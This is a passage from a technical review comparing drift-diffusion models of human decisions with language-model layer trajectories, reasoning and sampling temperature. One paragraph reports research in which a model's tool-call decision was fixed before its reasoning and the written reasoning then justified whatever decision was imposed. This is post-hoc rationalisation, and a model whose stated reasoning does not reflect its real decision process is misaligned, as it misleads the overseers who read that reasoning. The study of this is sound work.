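If leak and inhibition are equal, the last term vanishes and the difference follows the drift diffusion equation. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* lists mutual inhibition among circuit designs that earlier research showed to be equivalent to drift diffusion. If the leak is stronger, old evidence fades and recent evidence counts most. If inhibition is stronger, an early lead reinforces itself and the first evidence counts most. Uneven weighting of evidence therefore doesn't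 by itself rule out accumulation, and it can indicate the kind of accumulator involved.

### Changes of mind

People sometimes start to report one direction and finish by reporting the other. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) had three participants report the direction of the dots by moving a handle to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, yet on some trials the hand started towards one target and then curved towards the other. Most of these reversals corrected an error.

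Resulaj and colleagues attribute the reversals to a delay of 300 to 400 milliseconds between seeing and moving. Evidence from the last moments of the display arrives too late for the first decision, but the brain can still process it. In their model, the total evidence keeps changing after it reaches a bound. The person switches if the total reaches a second bound on the other side before a deadline, and otherwise keeps the first choice. On trials with a reversal, random fluctuations in the dots weakly favoured the first choice early on and later favoured the final choice, which supports this account.

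*Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) found reversals even when no further evidence followed the first decision, so late evidence doesn't explain every reversal. Most of these reversals came after slow first responses, which suggests a different mechanism.

The number of reversals also depends on the brain region measured. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* inferred the running total of evidence from neural activity and counted a change of mind only if the total stayed on each side of zero for at least 50 milliseconds and moved clearly away from it. Such changes were common in the anterior dorsal striatum and rare in the frontal orienting fields, another region involved in the decision. Similar minimums for duration and size would help with layer trajectories, where a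 brief lead of 0.1 for B may be noise in the lens.

### Whether neurons ramp or step

For years, the main neural evidence for accumulation came from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey brain involved in planning eye movements. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate of its neurons climbs gradually before a choice, and more steeply when the motion is strong.

A neuron's average firing rate can climb gradually even if its rate doesn't on any single trial. Suppose the rate jumps at 300 milliseconds on one trial, at 400 on another and at 500 on a third. The average of the three rises in small steps, and over hundreds of trials it becomes a smooth ramp. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted a single-jump model and a gradual diffusion model to individual trials from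 40 LIP neurons. The jump model fitted better for 31 of them.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in a technical comment on the report, objected that the comparison was unfair because the jump could occur at any time, whereas the diffusion always had to start at the same moment. The monkey may have used only a short stretch of each display. They also pointed to experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes instead of dots, each shape carrying a known amount of evidence. In those experiments, firing rates rose or fell a little after every shape, which a single jump cannot explain. Latimer and colleagues, in *Response to Comment*, answered that these points concerned extrapolations they had not made in their report.

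Later studies narrowed the dispute. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski, 2019) used a ramping model with a more flexible relation between accumulated evidence and firing rate. This model fitted about as many neurons as the stepping model, but for many neurons the fitted ramps were so noisy that they were hard to distinguish from steps.

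Recording many neurons at once largely avoids the need to average over trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from up to 203 LIP neurons at a time and combined their activity into one weighted sum. On single trials, this sum behaved like a drift-diffusion process. Its variance across trials grew with time, and its values at nearby times were correlated about as strongly as the theory predicts. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, studied rats judging whether more clicks came from the left or the right. Clicks drove the neural activity at first, and then the activity changed direction and evolved largely on its own. The timing of this change varied widely between trials, and only clicks that came before the change affected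 the rat's choice. A model of this process reproduced both ramping and stepping neurons, so the two patterns can occur in the same decision.

Averages of layer trajectories can mislead in the same way, because a smooth average may hide sudden switches at different layers. A sharp change in the average, however, can show that the switches happened at the same layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that on CommonsenseQA, the average rank of Qwen3-4B's eventual answer went from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25. For the average to fall that far, the eventual answer must have moved into first place at that layer on nearly every question where it wasn't already first.

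### What to test in a language model

The research on perceptual decisions suggests five tests.

| Prediction of an accumulation account | How to check it in a language model |
|---|---|
| The lead grows gradually, and faster when the evidence is strong | Compare the gap across layers, or across the text, on easy and hard questions |
| The options compete | See whether support for one candidate lowers the logit of another |
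| A stopping rule trades speed for accuracy | See whether hard questions take more layers or more text |
| Early and late evidence count equally, unless there is leak or inhibition | Move evidence around in the prompt and measure its influence at each position |
| Changing the accumulated total changes the choice | Edit the internal vectors that carry the total |

The second test needs logits because softmax lowers a candidate's probability when another candidate's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same. In the four-option example, the suggestion "I think the answer is B" raises B's logit by 1.4. A's probability then falls from 0.70 to 0.39 because softmax divides by a larger total, although A's logit is still 4. This would be inhibition only if A's logit also fell.

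### Competing answers across layers

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) make the closest comparison between layers and human decisions in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They tested whether a wrong answer leads in a model's earlier layers on questions where people are also tempted by one. For example, a person asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before the right answer, Springfield.

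The study covered 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two image models. It used six domains: recalling capitals, choosing between two possible capitals, classifying animals, resolving gender stereotypes, judging syllogisms and recognising distorted images. In the five text domains, some items had a tempting wrong answer (a whale is a mammal but seems like a fish) and others did not (a salmon is a fish).

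Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to compute, at each layer ℓ, the gap between the right answer and the wrong one:

gap_ℓ = log p_ℓ(right) − log p_ℓ(wrong)

Let m be the lowest gap at any layer, which is the point where the wrong answer did best. Their change-of-mind measure is then

CoM = 0 if m ≥ 0

CoM = min(0, gap_L) − m if m < 0

where L is the last layer. The second measure, time to decision, is the earliest layer from which the right answer stays level or ahead. If the right answer is never ahead, it equals L. (The paper prints a maximum in the formula where its description requires a minimum.)

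In the five-layer example, suppose that A is right and B is the tempting answer. The gaps are −0.1, −0.6, −0.8, 0.2 and 1.0, so m is −0.8, the change of mind is 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8, and the time to decision is layer 4. Both numbers would be the same if A's final lead were 5.0. If A had ended 0.3 behind, the change of mind would be 0.5, because B's lead would have shrunk from 0.8 to 0.3. If B's lead is largest at the last layer, the change of mind is zero, because the lead has not shrunk from its peak.

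Both measures were generally higher on items with a tempting wrong answer. When recalling capitals, OLMo-2 13B typically favoured the tempting city in the middle layers and the right one in later layers. Throughout the layers, GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the tempting city, and Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the right one. Medium-sized models tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores, even on items without a tempting answer. The largest models decided earliest, and a tempting answer delayed them less.

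Word frequency could explain much of this pattern. Chicago is a more common word than Springfield, and early layers tend to favour common words, as Gupta and colleagues found. In the control items, the right answer is often the more common word, as with Paris against Marseille or "fish" against "mammal". A preference for common words would therefore produce a change of mind in items like Chicago against Springfield but not in the controls, even if the early layers did nothing to answer the question. The tuned lens gave similar results, but in the early layers it too mostly reflects how common a word is.

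The exceptions also fit this explanation. For gender stereotypes and syllogisms, the change-of-mind measure was not reliably higher on items with a tempting wrong answer. In these domains the same words, such as "woman" and "man" or "valid" and "invalid", are right answers in both groups of items, so differences in word frequency largely cancel out. But time to decision was still generally higher in these domains when the wrong answer was tempting, which word frequency doesn't readily explain. Scoring Chicago and Springfield after an unrelated prompt would show how much of Chicago's lead is unrelated to the question.

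### Predicting how people respond

Hu and colleagues also asked whether layer trajectories predict human behaviour better than the final layer does. They recorded the keystrokes of 56 people typing the names of capitals and the choices 41 people made between two cities. For the other tasks they used existing data, including the paths of participants' mouse pointers as they moved towards an answer.

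For each human measure, they first fitted a regression with four quantities from the final layer: the entropy, the right answer's rank, its log-probability, and the gap between the right and wrong answers. They then added one measure across the layers, such as the change of mind, and computed a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support the two regressions. The data favoured the larger regression in many combinations of model, task and human measure. This result also held for images and against a baseline from the middle layer.

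The size of the gain is hard to judge because Hu and colleagues report a Bayes factor for every combination but no overall figure. They also count any value above 1 as an improvement, though a value only slightly above 1 is very weak evidence. Many layer measures explained almost none of the variation in human responses. Larger models predicted people's responses better for syllogisms and for choosing between capitals, but worse for animals.

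Even a strong correlation with human timing would not show that layers correspond to moments in a human decision. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs Beyond Surprisal*, found that human reading times also correlate with how a model's internal vectors change from word to word within a single layer. Barenholtz fitted a straight line through GPT-2's vectors at three successive words and measured how far the vector at the next word fell from that line. People read predictable words about 0.8% more slowly when the distance was large, compared with a slowdown of about 4% for improbable words that stayed close to the line.

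### Whether hard questions take more layers

In the drift diffusion model, weak evidence takes longer to reach a bound. Qwen3-4B showed no such delay when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compared datasets. Its decision layer was the same for CommonsenseQA as for SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions on which its final accuracy was only 41%. Llama-3.1-8B did have a later decision layer on SuperGPQA, 23 instead of 18. Neither further training on each dataset nor changing the number of options from three to five moved the decision layer in either model.

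These results describe whole datasets, and questions within a dataset may differ. Kim and colleagues found a weak link between settling late and being wrong, but Hu and colleagues found that time to decision varied with the type of item.

The use of option letters may explain some of the disagreement. A model has to identify both the best option and its letter. If it converts its chosen option into a letter at a fixed layer, the letters will appear to separate suddenly even if support for the options themselves grew gradually over earlier layers. Comparing the scores of the letters and the answer words on the same questions would test this.

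### Counting letters that arrive one at a time

Researchers can control the evidence much more precisely if it arrives in pieces. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven language models one letter per turn of a conversation and asked which of two target letters, say A and B, had appeared more often. The best strategy is to keep a running total, adding 1 for each A and subtracting 1 for each B, so that every letter has the same weight. The basic version used 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other.

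They measured the weight of each position with a regression on many sequences:

final score for A minus final score for B = b + Σ w_i x_i

Here x_i is +1, −1 or 0 (for other letters), and w_i is the influence of position i. Equal weights would plot as a flat line. When the models had to answer at once, the first letters had a little influence, the middle ones had almost none, and the last ones had by far the most. For example, suppose the sequence is A, A, A, B, B, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. Equal weights give a total of +1, so the answer is A. Weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 give 0.4 − 1.4 = −1.0, so the answer is B.

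A leaky accumulator would also favour recent letters, but it doesn't explain how direct answers changed with length. Xue and colleagues kept the difference in letter counts at 10% of the letters, so it grew in proportion to the number of letters n. In an accumulator that adds random noise at each step, the noise grows only with √n, so accuracy should rise with length, or rise and then level off if the accumulator leaks. Instead, the models gave the right answer less probability on longer sequences. In most conditions, their average score was no better than that of an uninformed guess.

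When the models could reason in writing before answering, their scores improved and the weights became nearly even. Xue and colleagues found that the models' attention at the final answer was still concentrated on the first and last letters. In the examples they inspected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts, and attended to those counts when answering. This suggests the reasoning built a total that had not existed before. But Xue and colleagues did not check whether the models' internal vectors already contained a total. If they did, the reasoning may only have made it easier to use.

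The amount of reasoning depended mainly on how many letters there were to recount, and fell only slightly when the difference between the counts was larger. The models' reasoning was therefore much closer to a process that goes through the whole list, which takes about as long whatever the difference, than to one with a bound, which would stop early when one letter was far ahead.

In another experiment, models played ten games in one conversation without written reasoning and learned after each game whether they had been right. Over the ten games, they became more confident but less accurate, choosing less randomly while giving less probability to the right answer. They also put more weight on the last letter. The growing length of the conversation may have caused some of this decline. The tested models use at most 12 billion parameters for each token, and larger models may count better without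 reasoning.

### Weighing evidence of different strength

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on a task in which some evidence is more informative than the rest. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and each of the others shows red half the time. The player tries one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one.

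A red result raises the log-odds that the button is biased by log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and a green one lowers them by log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. Two reds and a green therefore make a button less likely to be biased than it was before the first try. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games, and people succeeded in about 61%, similar to the best models. With extended reasoning, the models' losses from using evidence poorly fell by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from choosing poorly which button to try fell by only 3.0 points.

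Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter, β, that describes how players weight the rounds. If β is zero, every round counts equally. If it is positive, evidence from d rounds ago counts e^(−βd) times as much as the latest, and if it is negative, the earliest rounds count most. With β = 0.5, for example, a result from four rounds ago has 14% of its original weight. The fits suggest that extended reasoning makes models accumulate evidence more like people do. The internal vectors of GPT-OSS 20B also followed the round-to-round changes that the fitted model predicted, but this correlation does not show that the vectors determined the choice.

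### Changing a running count

Researchers can test whether a model uses an accumulated total by changing the total and checking whether the answer changes with it. Dai and Fan (2026) did this in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, using the simpler task of counting identical items. Across 205 models, exact counting broke down at a median of 50 items. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% within a range about a tenth as long as the model's limit. A noisy accumulator should fail more gradually, because its error grows a little with each item.

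Dai and Fan trained probes that could read the count from internal vectors in six open models. Changing the count at the final token, where the model was about to answer, had almost no effect. Shifting it at every item, from the middle layers onward, moved the answer in three models by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift, so raising the internal count by 10 raised the answer by 2 to 5. Random changes of the same size had little effect. The shift did not move the answer in the other three models, and where it did, the effect nearly vanished on sequences longer than the models could count reliably.

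A perfect accumulator would move by the full shift. The partial response may mean that the edit captured only part of the representation, or that the models also used other information about sequence length. Either way, the count the probe could read had some influence on the answer in half the models and none detectable in the rest.

Dai and Fan had more success when they replaced whole vectors. They copied the vectors of the last 8 to 12 items from a sequence with a different count, then let the model continue with new items. GPT-OSS 20B answered exactly as if it had started from the copied count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and GPT-OSS 120B in 7 of 18. This shows that some models carry a running count from one item to the next, although whole vectors may also contain other information.

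They also applied this method to a task in which Gemma 4 26B had to keep track of objects that swapped places. After the replacement, 28% to 59% of the model's immediate answers gave the locations from the other sequence, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit. When the model reasoned in writing, it reread the list of swaps and undid the effect in 38 of 39 cases. A language model can go back to any earlier part of its prompt, but an animal watching moving dots can't see the earlier dots again, so its brain has to keep some kind of total.

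Rereading the input is not always enough. Across 77 models that could answer with or without reasoning, reasoning produced no median improvement in counting identical items. Dai and Fan suggest that a model cannot match a written note such as "20 so far" to one item among many identical ones. The letters in Xue and colleagues' task were easier to list again because they differed and came in separate turns.

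### Why layers are a poor match

Apart from the normalisation, the final gap is the sum of the layers' contributions. But each layer has its own weights and performs a different operation on what the earlier layers produced, so these contributions are not repeated samples of noisy evidence. Some layers convert an answer into a letter or copy a label from an example.

An ordinary transformer also uses all its layers on every question, however obvious the answer, so it cannot trade speed for accuracy within a pass. It has no bound at which processing stops, so if A were 3.0 ahead at layer 3, layers 4 and 5 would still run and could reverse the lead. Such a reversal in the lens differs from the changes of mind that Resulaj and colleagues studied, in which a person had already committed to an action.

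The last difference is the source of randomness. In the dots task, repeating the same display can lead to a different choice, because noise in the brain also affects the total. Running a model again on the same prompt gives the same scores at every layer, apart from small rounding differences. Sampled answers vary because they are drawn at random after the last layer.

For layers, the comparison with evidence accumulation is mostly a metaphor. A wrong answer can lead at first and then be overtaken, and some kinds of question settle later than others, but there is no good evidence that a common process explains both. In particular, A taking the lead late does not imply that the decision was close. The size of the final gap is better evidence of how close it was.

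### Why written reasoning is a closer match

The comparison with evidence accumulation is much more plausible for a model's written reasoning than for its computation across layers. A model that reasons in writing can take more steps on some questions than on others. Sampling also adds randomness with every token, which can build up because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Any counts the model writes down give it something like an accumulated total.

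However, the steps of a written argument are rarely independent. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised model that draws a first hypothesis and then writes reasoning steps that depend on it, which therefore tend to agree with it whether or not it is right. Suppose each of five steps appears to support A with log-odds of 1.0. If the steps were independent, the total would be 5.0, or a probability of 99.3%. If the last four only repeat the first, the total is still 1.0, or 73%, and a model that adds up all five will be far too confident. Real reasoning is less rigid, since models sometimes drop an earlier answer.

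Some decisions are also largely settled before the model writes anything. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reasoning models would call a tool, meaning an external program. A probe could predict the decision from the model's internal vectors, sometimes before the first token of reasoning. Shifting those vectors changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. When a decision is settled this early, longer reasoning does not mean that the model needed more evidence to decide.

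Models often continue writing long after their preferred answer has stopped changing, so the end of the text does not reliably show that a bound has been reached. Sampling randomness also differs from the many small fluctuations in the drift diffusion model, because most sampled tokens barely affect the answer while a forking token can decide it.

The drift diffusion formulas are therefore not safe for forecasting how often a reasoning model will change its answer, even though its reasoning resembles accumulation in some ways. Sampling repeated continuations and counting their outcomes requires no assumption about bounds or independent steps. When the model answers immediately, the final gap between the candidates gives the odds of the single random draw that picks the answer.

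## Forecasting the effect of sampling temperature

Temperature is the only kind of pressure whose effect on a one-token answer can be calculated exactly from the logits, without a theory of how the model produced them. The forecast is much less reliable for answers with many tokens.

### The exact forecast for one token

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax step. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a study of randomness in AI agents, gives the standard formula:

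p_T(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

As with the gap, the total cancels between two candidates, which leaves

p_T(A) / p_T(B) = e^((z_A − z_B)/T)

The log-odds of A over B therefore equal the gap divided by the temperature. In the four-option example, the gap is 1.0, so the log-odds are 2.0 at T = 0.5 and 0.5 at T = 2.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 7.4 |
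| 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.6 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, which by convention means greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, A remains the most probable answer because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change their order.

B's probability rises with temperature to a peak of about 0.31 near T = 2.2, then falls towards 0.25, where all four options are equally likely. Any candidate's probability rises with temperature as long as its logit is below the probability-weighted average logit. That average falls as the temperature rises, so a candidate's probability can have at most one peak.

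*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) found the same shapes in much longer answers. The study tested four open models on programming, mathematics and questions about what story characters believe, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, as temperature rose, the probability of a correct answer either started at 1 and fell, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. Many easy questions peaked just above a temperature of zero, so a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong answer. A close, correct runner-up would produce this pattern.

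The formula also works without access to the logits. If a model answers A in 70 of 100 samples at T = 1 and B in 26, the estimated gap is log(70/26) ≈ 1.0, which can be put into the formula to get the forecast for T = 0.5.

### How repeated draws bring out a rival

A user who asks once at T = 1 will probably see A, but a user who asks ten times will probably see B as well. If a candidate has probability p, it appears at least once in n independent draws with probability

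1 − (1 − p)^n

The probability that B appears at least once in ten draws is 1 − 0.744^10 ≈ 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.72 at T = 0.5. For D at T = 1, it is 0.12, and a researcher would need about 230 draws to see D with 95% probability. At T = 2, D appears in about half of all sets of ten draws.

Small samples therefore reveal close rivals but miss distant ones, and forecasts for very rare outputs must extrapolate from few queries to many. Spreading the draws over several temperatures has little advantage over choosing one temperature well. Orly and colleagues computed the best possible mix of temperatures for getting at least one correct answer. It beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for some numbers of draws, but most of this advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit the number of draws.

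### Cut-offs that remove a rival

Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, as the running example does, is riskier at high temperatures. If 100,000 other tokens each have a logit of −12, their combined probability is 0.8% at T = 1, 22% at T = 1.3 and 94% at T = 2. The formula still gives the correct odds between A and B, but at T = 2 the model rarely picks either.

To prevent this, most systems can discard unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the rest to sum to 1. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, compares several of these cut-offs:

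- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p drops any token that is less probable than a set fraction of the top token's probability.

A discarded rival has a probability of exactly zero, so it will not appear however many times the user asks. Setting top-k to 2 discards C and D, and B's probability at T = 1 rises slightly to 0.27. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 keeps a rival only if its gap is at most log(20) × T, or about 3.0 × T. At T = 0.5 this limit is 1.5, so min-p keeps B and discards C.

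For top-p and min-p, the result also depends on whether the software applies the temperature or the cut-off first. With top-p at p = 0.8 and T = 0.5, applying the temperature first raises A's probability from 0.70 to 0.88, which exceeds 0.8, so the cut-off removes B. If the cut-off comes first, A has only 0.70, so B stays in the set and ends up with a probability of 0.12. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, applies the cut-off first by default. Reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, but accuracy would not show whether a particular competing answer had been removed.

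### Why the forecast weakens for long answers

In a long answer, temperature acts at every token, so small changes in token probabilities compound. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and at each one the model has a 99% chance of choosing its top token at T = 1 and a 1% chance of choosing a single alternative. The chance of choosing the top token every time is 87% at T = 0.7, 37% at T = 1 and 6% at T = 1.3. Many of the alternatives are harmless, such as a synonym, so the share of changed texts is a poor guide to the share of changed answers.

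Some departures from the most probable token decide the answer, as happens at forking tokens, and temperature can then change even the ranking of the candidate answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves a version of this in a simplified model. Lowering the temperature always favours the more probable next token, even if a less probable one leads to a much more probable complete text.

Suppose a model sampled at T = 1 begins its reasoning with "First" 60% of the time and "Since" 40% of the time. After "Since" it always answers A. After "First" it answers B, C or D with equal probability. A is then the most common answer, with a share of 0.40 against 0.20 for each of the others. At T = 0.5, A's share falls to 0.31 because the lower temperature makes "First" more likely, and at T = 0 the model never answers A. Applying the one-token formula to the shares at T = 1 would wrongly predict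 that A rises to 0.57 at T = 0.5. A forecaster who knows only the shares of the final answers at one temperature cannot tell which way they will move at another.

High temperatures can also stop a model from giving any answer. La Rosa tested 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro and 50 from GSM8K. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six models, the share of replies that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the share that stated a wrong answer did not rise.

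In these models, the lost probability went to text without an answer rather than to the runner-up, so a forecast based only on the gap between options would have predicted the wrong kind of failure. A separate model labelled every sampled reply from Llama-3.1-8B that was cut off at T = 1.3 as degenerate, and those cut off at T = 0.7 as coherent but too long. Discarding unlikely tokens mostly fixed the problem. For each fragile model in this comparison, the best threshold brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, where accuracy was already stable, discarding tokens had no clear benefit.

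Losses were larger on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where solutions are about half as long and only two of the 13 models lost more than 12 points. The MMLU-Pro questions all came from the business category, but a second set drawn from all 14 categories showed a similar contrast between the three models tested on it.

### Accuracy and consistency in practice

Average accuracy often changes little across ordinary temperatures. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 on 1,094 questions for four recent open models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 points. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which had GPT 5.4 judge the quality of engineering requirements, median accuracy was 0.64 at T = 0 and 0.66 at T = 1.

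A model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right. Suppose that a model's top answer always has a probability of 0.7 and its runner-up 0.3, and that the top answer is right on half the questions and the runner-up on the other half. Accuracy is 50% at both T = 0 and T = 1, but at T = 1 the model gives the runner-up 30% of the time. *LLM4Trust* (2026) similarly reports that lower temperatures made models more consistent over five runs of the same task, but that temperature had no clear relationship with accuracy.

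Consistency is therefore a better test of the forecast, and it varies widely between models. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) measured how often three runs agreed in two classification studies. Mistral Large's agreement rate fell from 0.973 at T = 0 to 0.828 at T = 1.5 in the first study, and from 0.911 to 0.611 in the second. One GPT model's rate stayed between 0.968 and 0.980. Larger gaps between candidate answers would explain the GPT model's stability, but consistency figures alone cannot confirm this.

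Some reasoning models do not let users change the temperature, so it helps to check this before making a forecast. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface returns an error when a user sets the temperature of a reasoning model. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting the temperature of its reasoning model causes no error but has no effect. If a researcher sets T = 0 on a model that ignores the setting and the answers still vary, the cause may be ordinary sampling at a temperature the provider chose.

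### Near-ties at temperature zero

As the temperature approaches zero, the log-odds, gap/T, grow without limit, so the probability of sampling the top token approaches 1, however small its lead. A tiny error in the logits can therefore change the answer. Computers round after every operation, so the order of addition can affect a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

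In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation at temperature zero to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. On a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

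*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a swap. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between their log-probabilities changed by about 0.12, which would make little difference to a random draw but reversed the greedy choice.

The gap is a good guide to which tokens might change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its top token at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 62 of the 1,405 positions with gaps below 0.05 and at none of the 31,235 with larger gaps. A change was still unlikely at a small gap, as more than 95% of the positions below 0.05 kept their top token.

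These figures are for float16, a 16-bit number format. Rounding errors were eight times as large in bfloat16, a common but less precise format, and almost zero in the 32-bit format. A lead of 1.0, like A's in the running example, was far larger than the errors in any of the three.

When a model's chosen token changes, the replacement is usually the runner-up. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens across five open models and three benchmarks. In four of the models, the original token and its replacement were the top two candidates in 94% to 99% of these cases, and the replacement was always among the top three. In the fifth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they were the top two in 70% of cases, and about a tenth of the replacements ranked below fiftieth. Rounding error alone is a poor explanation for such large jumps in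 rank.

Even a low rate of token changes affects most long replies. At the 0.48% rate observed for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, a 500-token reply would have a 91% chance of containing at least one change if changes were independent. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU model, GPU count and batch size. With bfloat16, more than 90% of a reasoning model's replies to mathematics problems differed between setups, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. On the AIME 2024 competition, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the setups was 9.15 percentage points. The competition has 30 problems, so a single changed answer can move accuracy by 3.3 points.

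### Correct answers that sampling does not reach

A large set of samples does not always include every answer a model might give. The main example is *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. The study drew 1,000 answers per question at T = 1. It also trained a probe that uses a model's internal vectors, after the model has processed a question together with a proposed answer, to score whether the answer is right.

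On the 56% of questions where all the sampled answers were wrong, Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus with a name similar to that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The full answer, "Volvo Buses", had almost no probability and never appeared in the samples, but the probe ranked it first.

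Raising the temperature would be a poor way to find such answers. If an answer were a single token with a probability of one in a million, T = 2 would reduce the odds of "BMW" over it from about 760,000 to 1 to about 870 to 1. But it would also make every other improbable token more likely, and the right answer would be lost among them. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the right answer to the list.

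The temperature formula still correctly forecasts that the model will almost never say "Volvo Buses". These results don't show that "Volvo Buses" was competing with "BMW" when the model replied, because the probe uses vectors computed after the model has read the proposed answer, and recognising a right answer is easier than producing it. Some cases may also be luck, since the right answer is more likely to rank first by chance when the samples contain few distinct wrong ones. But a model that recognises an answer it never samples might adopt that answer if someone else suggested it, and sampling the original question wouldn't reveal this.

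### How post-training changes what a temperature does

A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, and also tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this concentration with the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. The branching factor can be read as the effective number of options for the next token, and is about 2.2 in the four-option example.

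Post-training divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases lowered it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. With so few plausible alternatives, temperature has less effect on the output. The table shows accuracy on the science and mathematics part of MMLU at a mild setting (T = 0.6, top-p 0.9) and at T = 1 with no cut-off.

| Model | Mild setting | T = 1, no cut-off | Relative loss |
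|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, post-trained | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

The two 70B models are almost equally accurate at the mild setting, so their accuracy there does not predict how differently they respond to temperature. The post-trained 8B model lost about as much accuracy as the 70B base model, so post-training alone does not guarantee stability.

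No single factor converts a model's temperature before post-training into an equivalent temperature afterwards, because post-training widens some gaps more than others and also changes which candidate leads. If it instead doubled every gap, the formula implies that the new model at T = 2 would behave exactly like the old one at T = 1. The effect of temperature also depends on the details of the training. La Rosa compared two models built on the same Llama-3.1-8B base. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, Meta's own version lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while Hermes-3, from another developer, lost 19.

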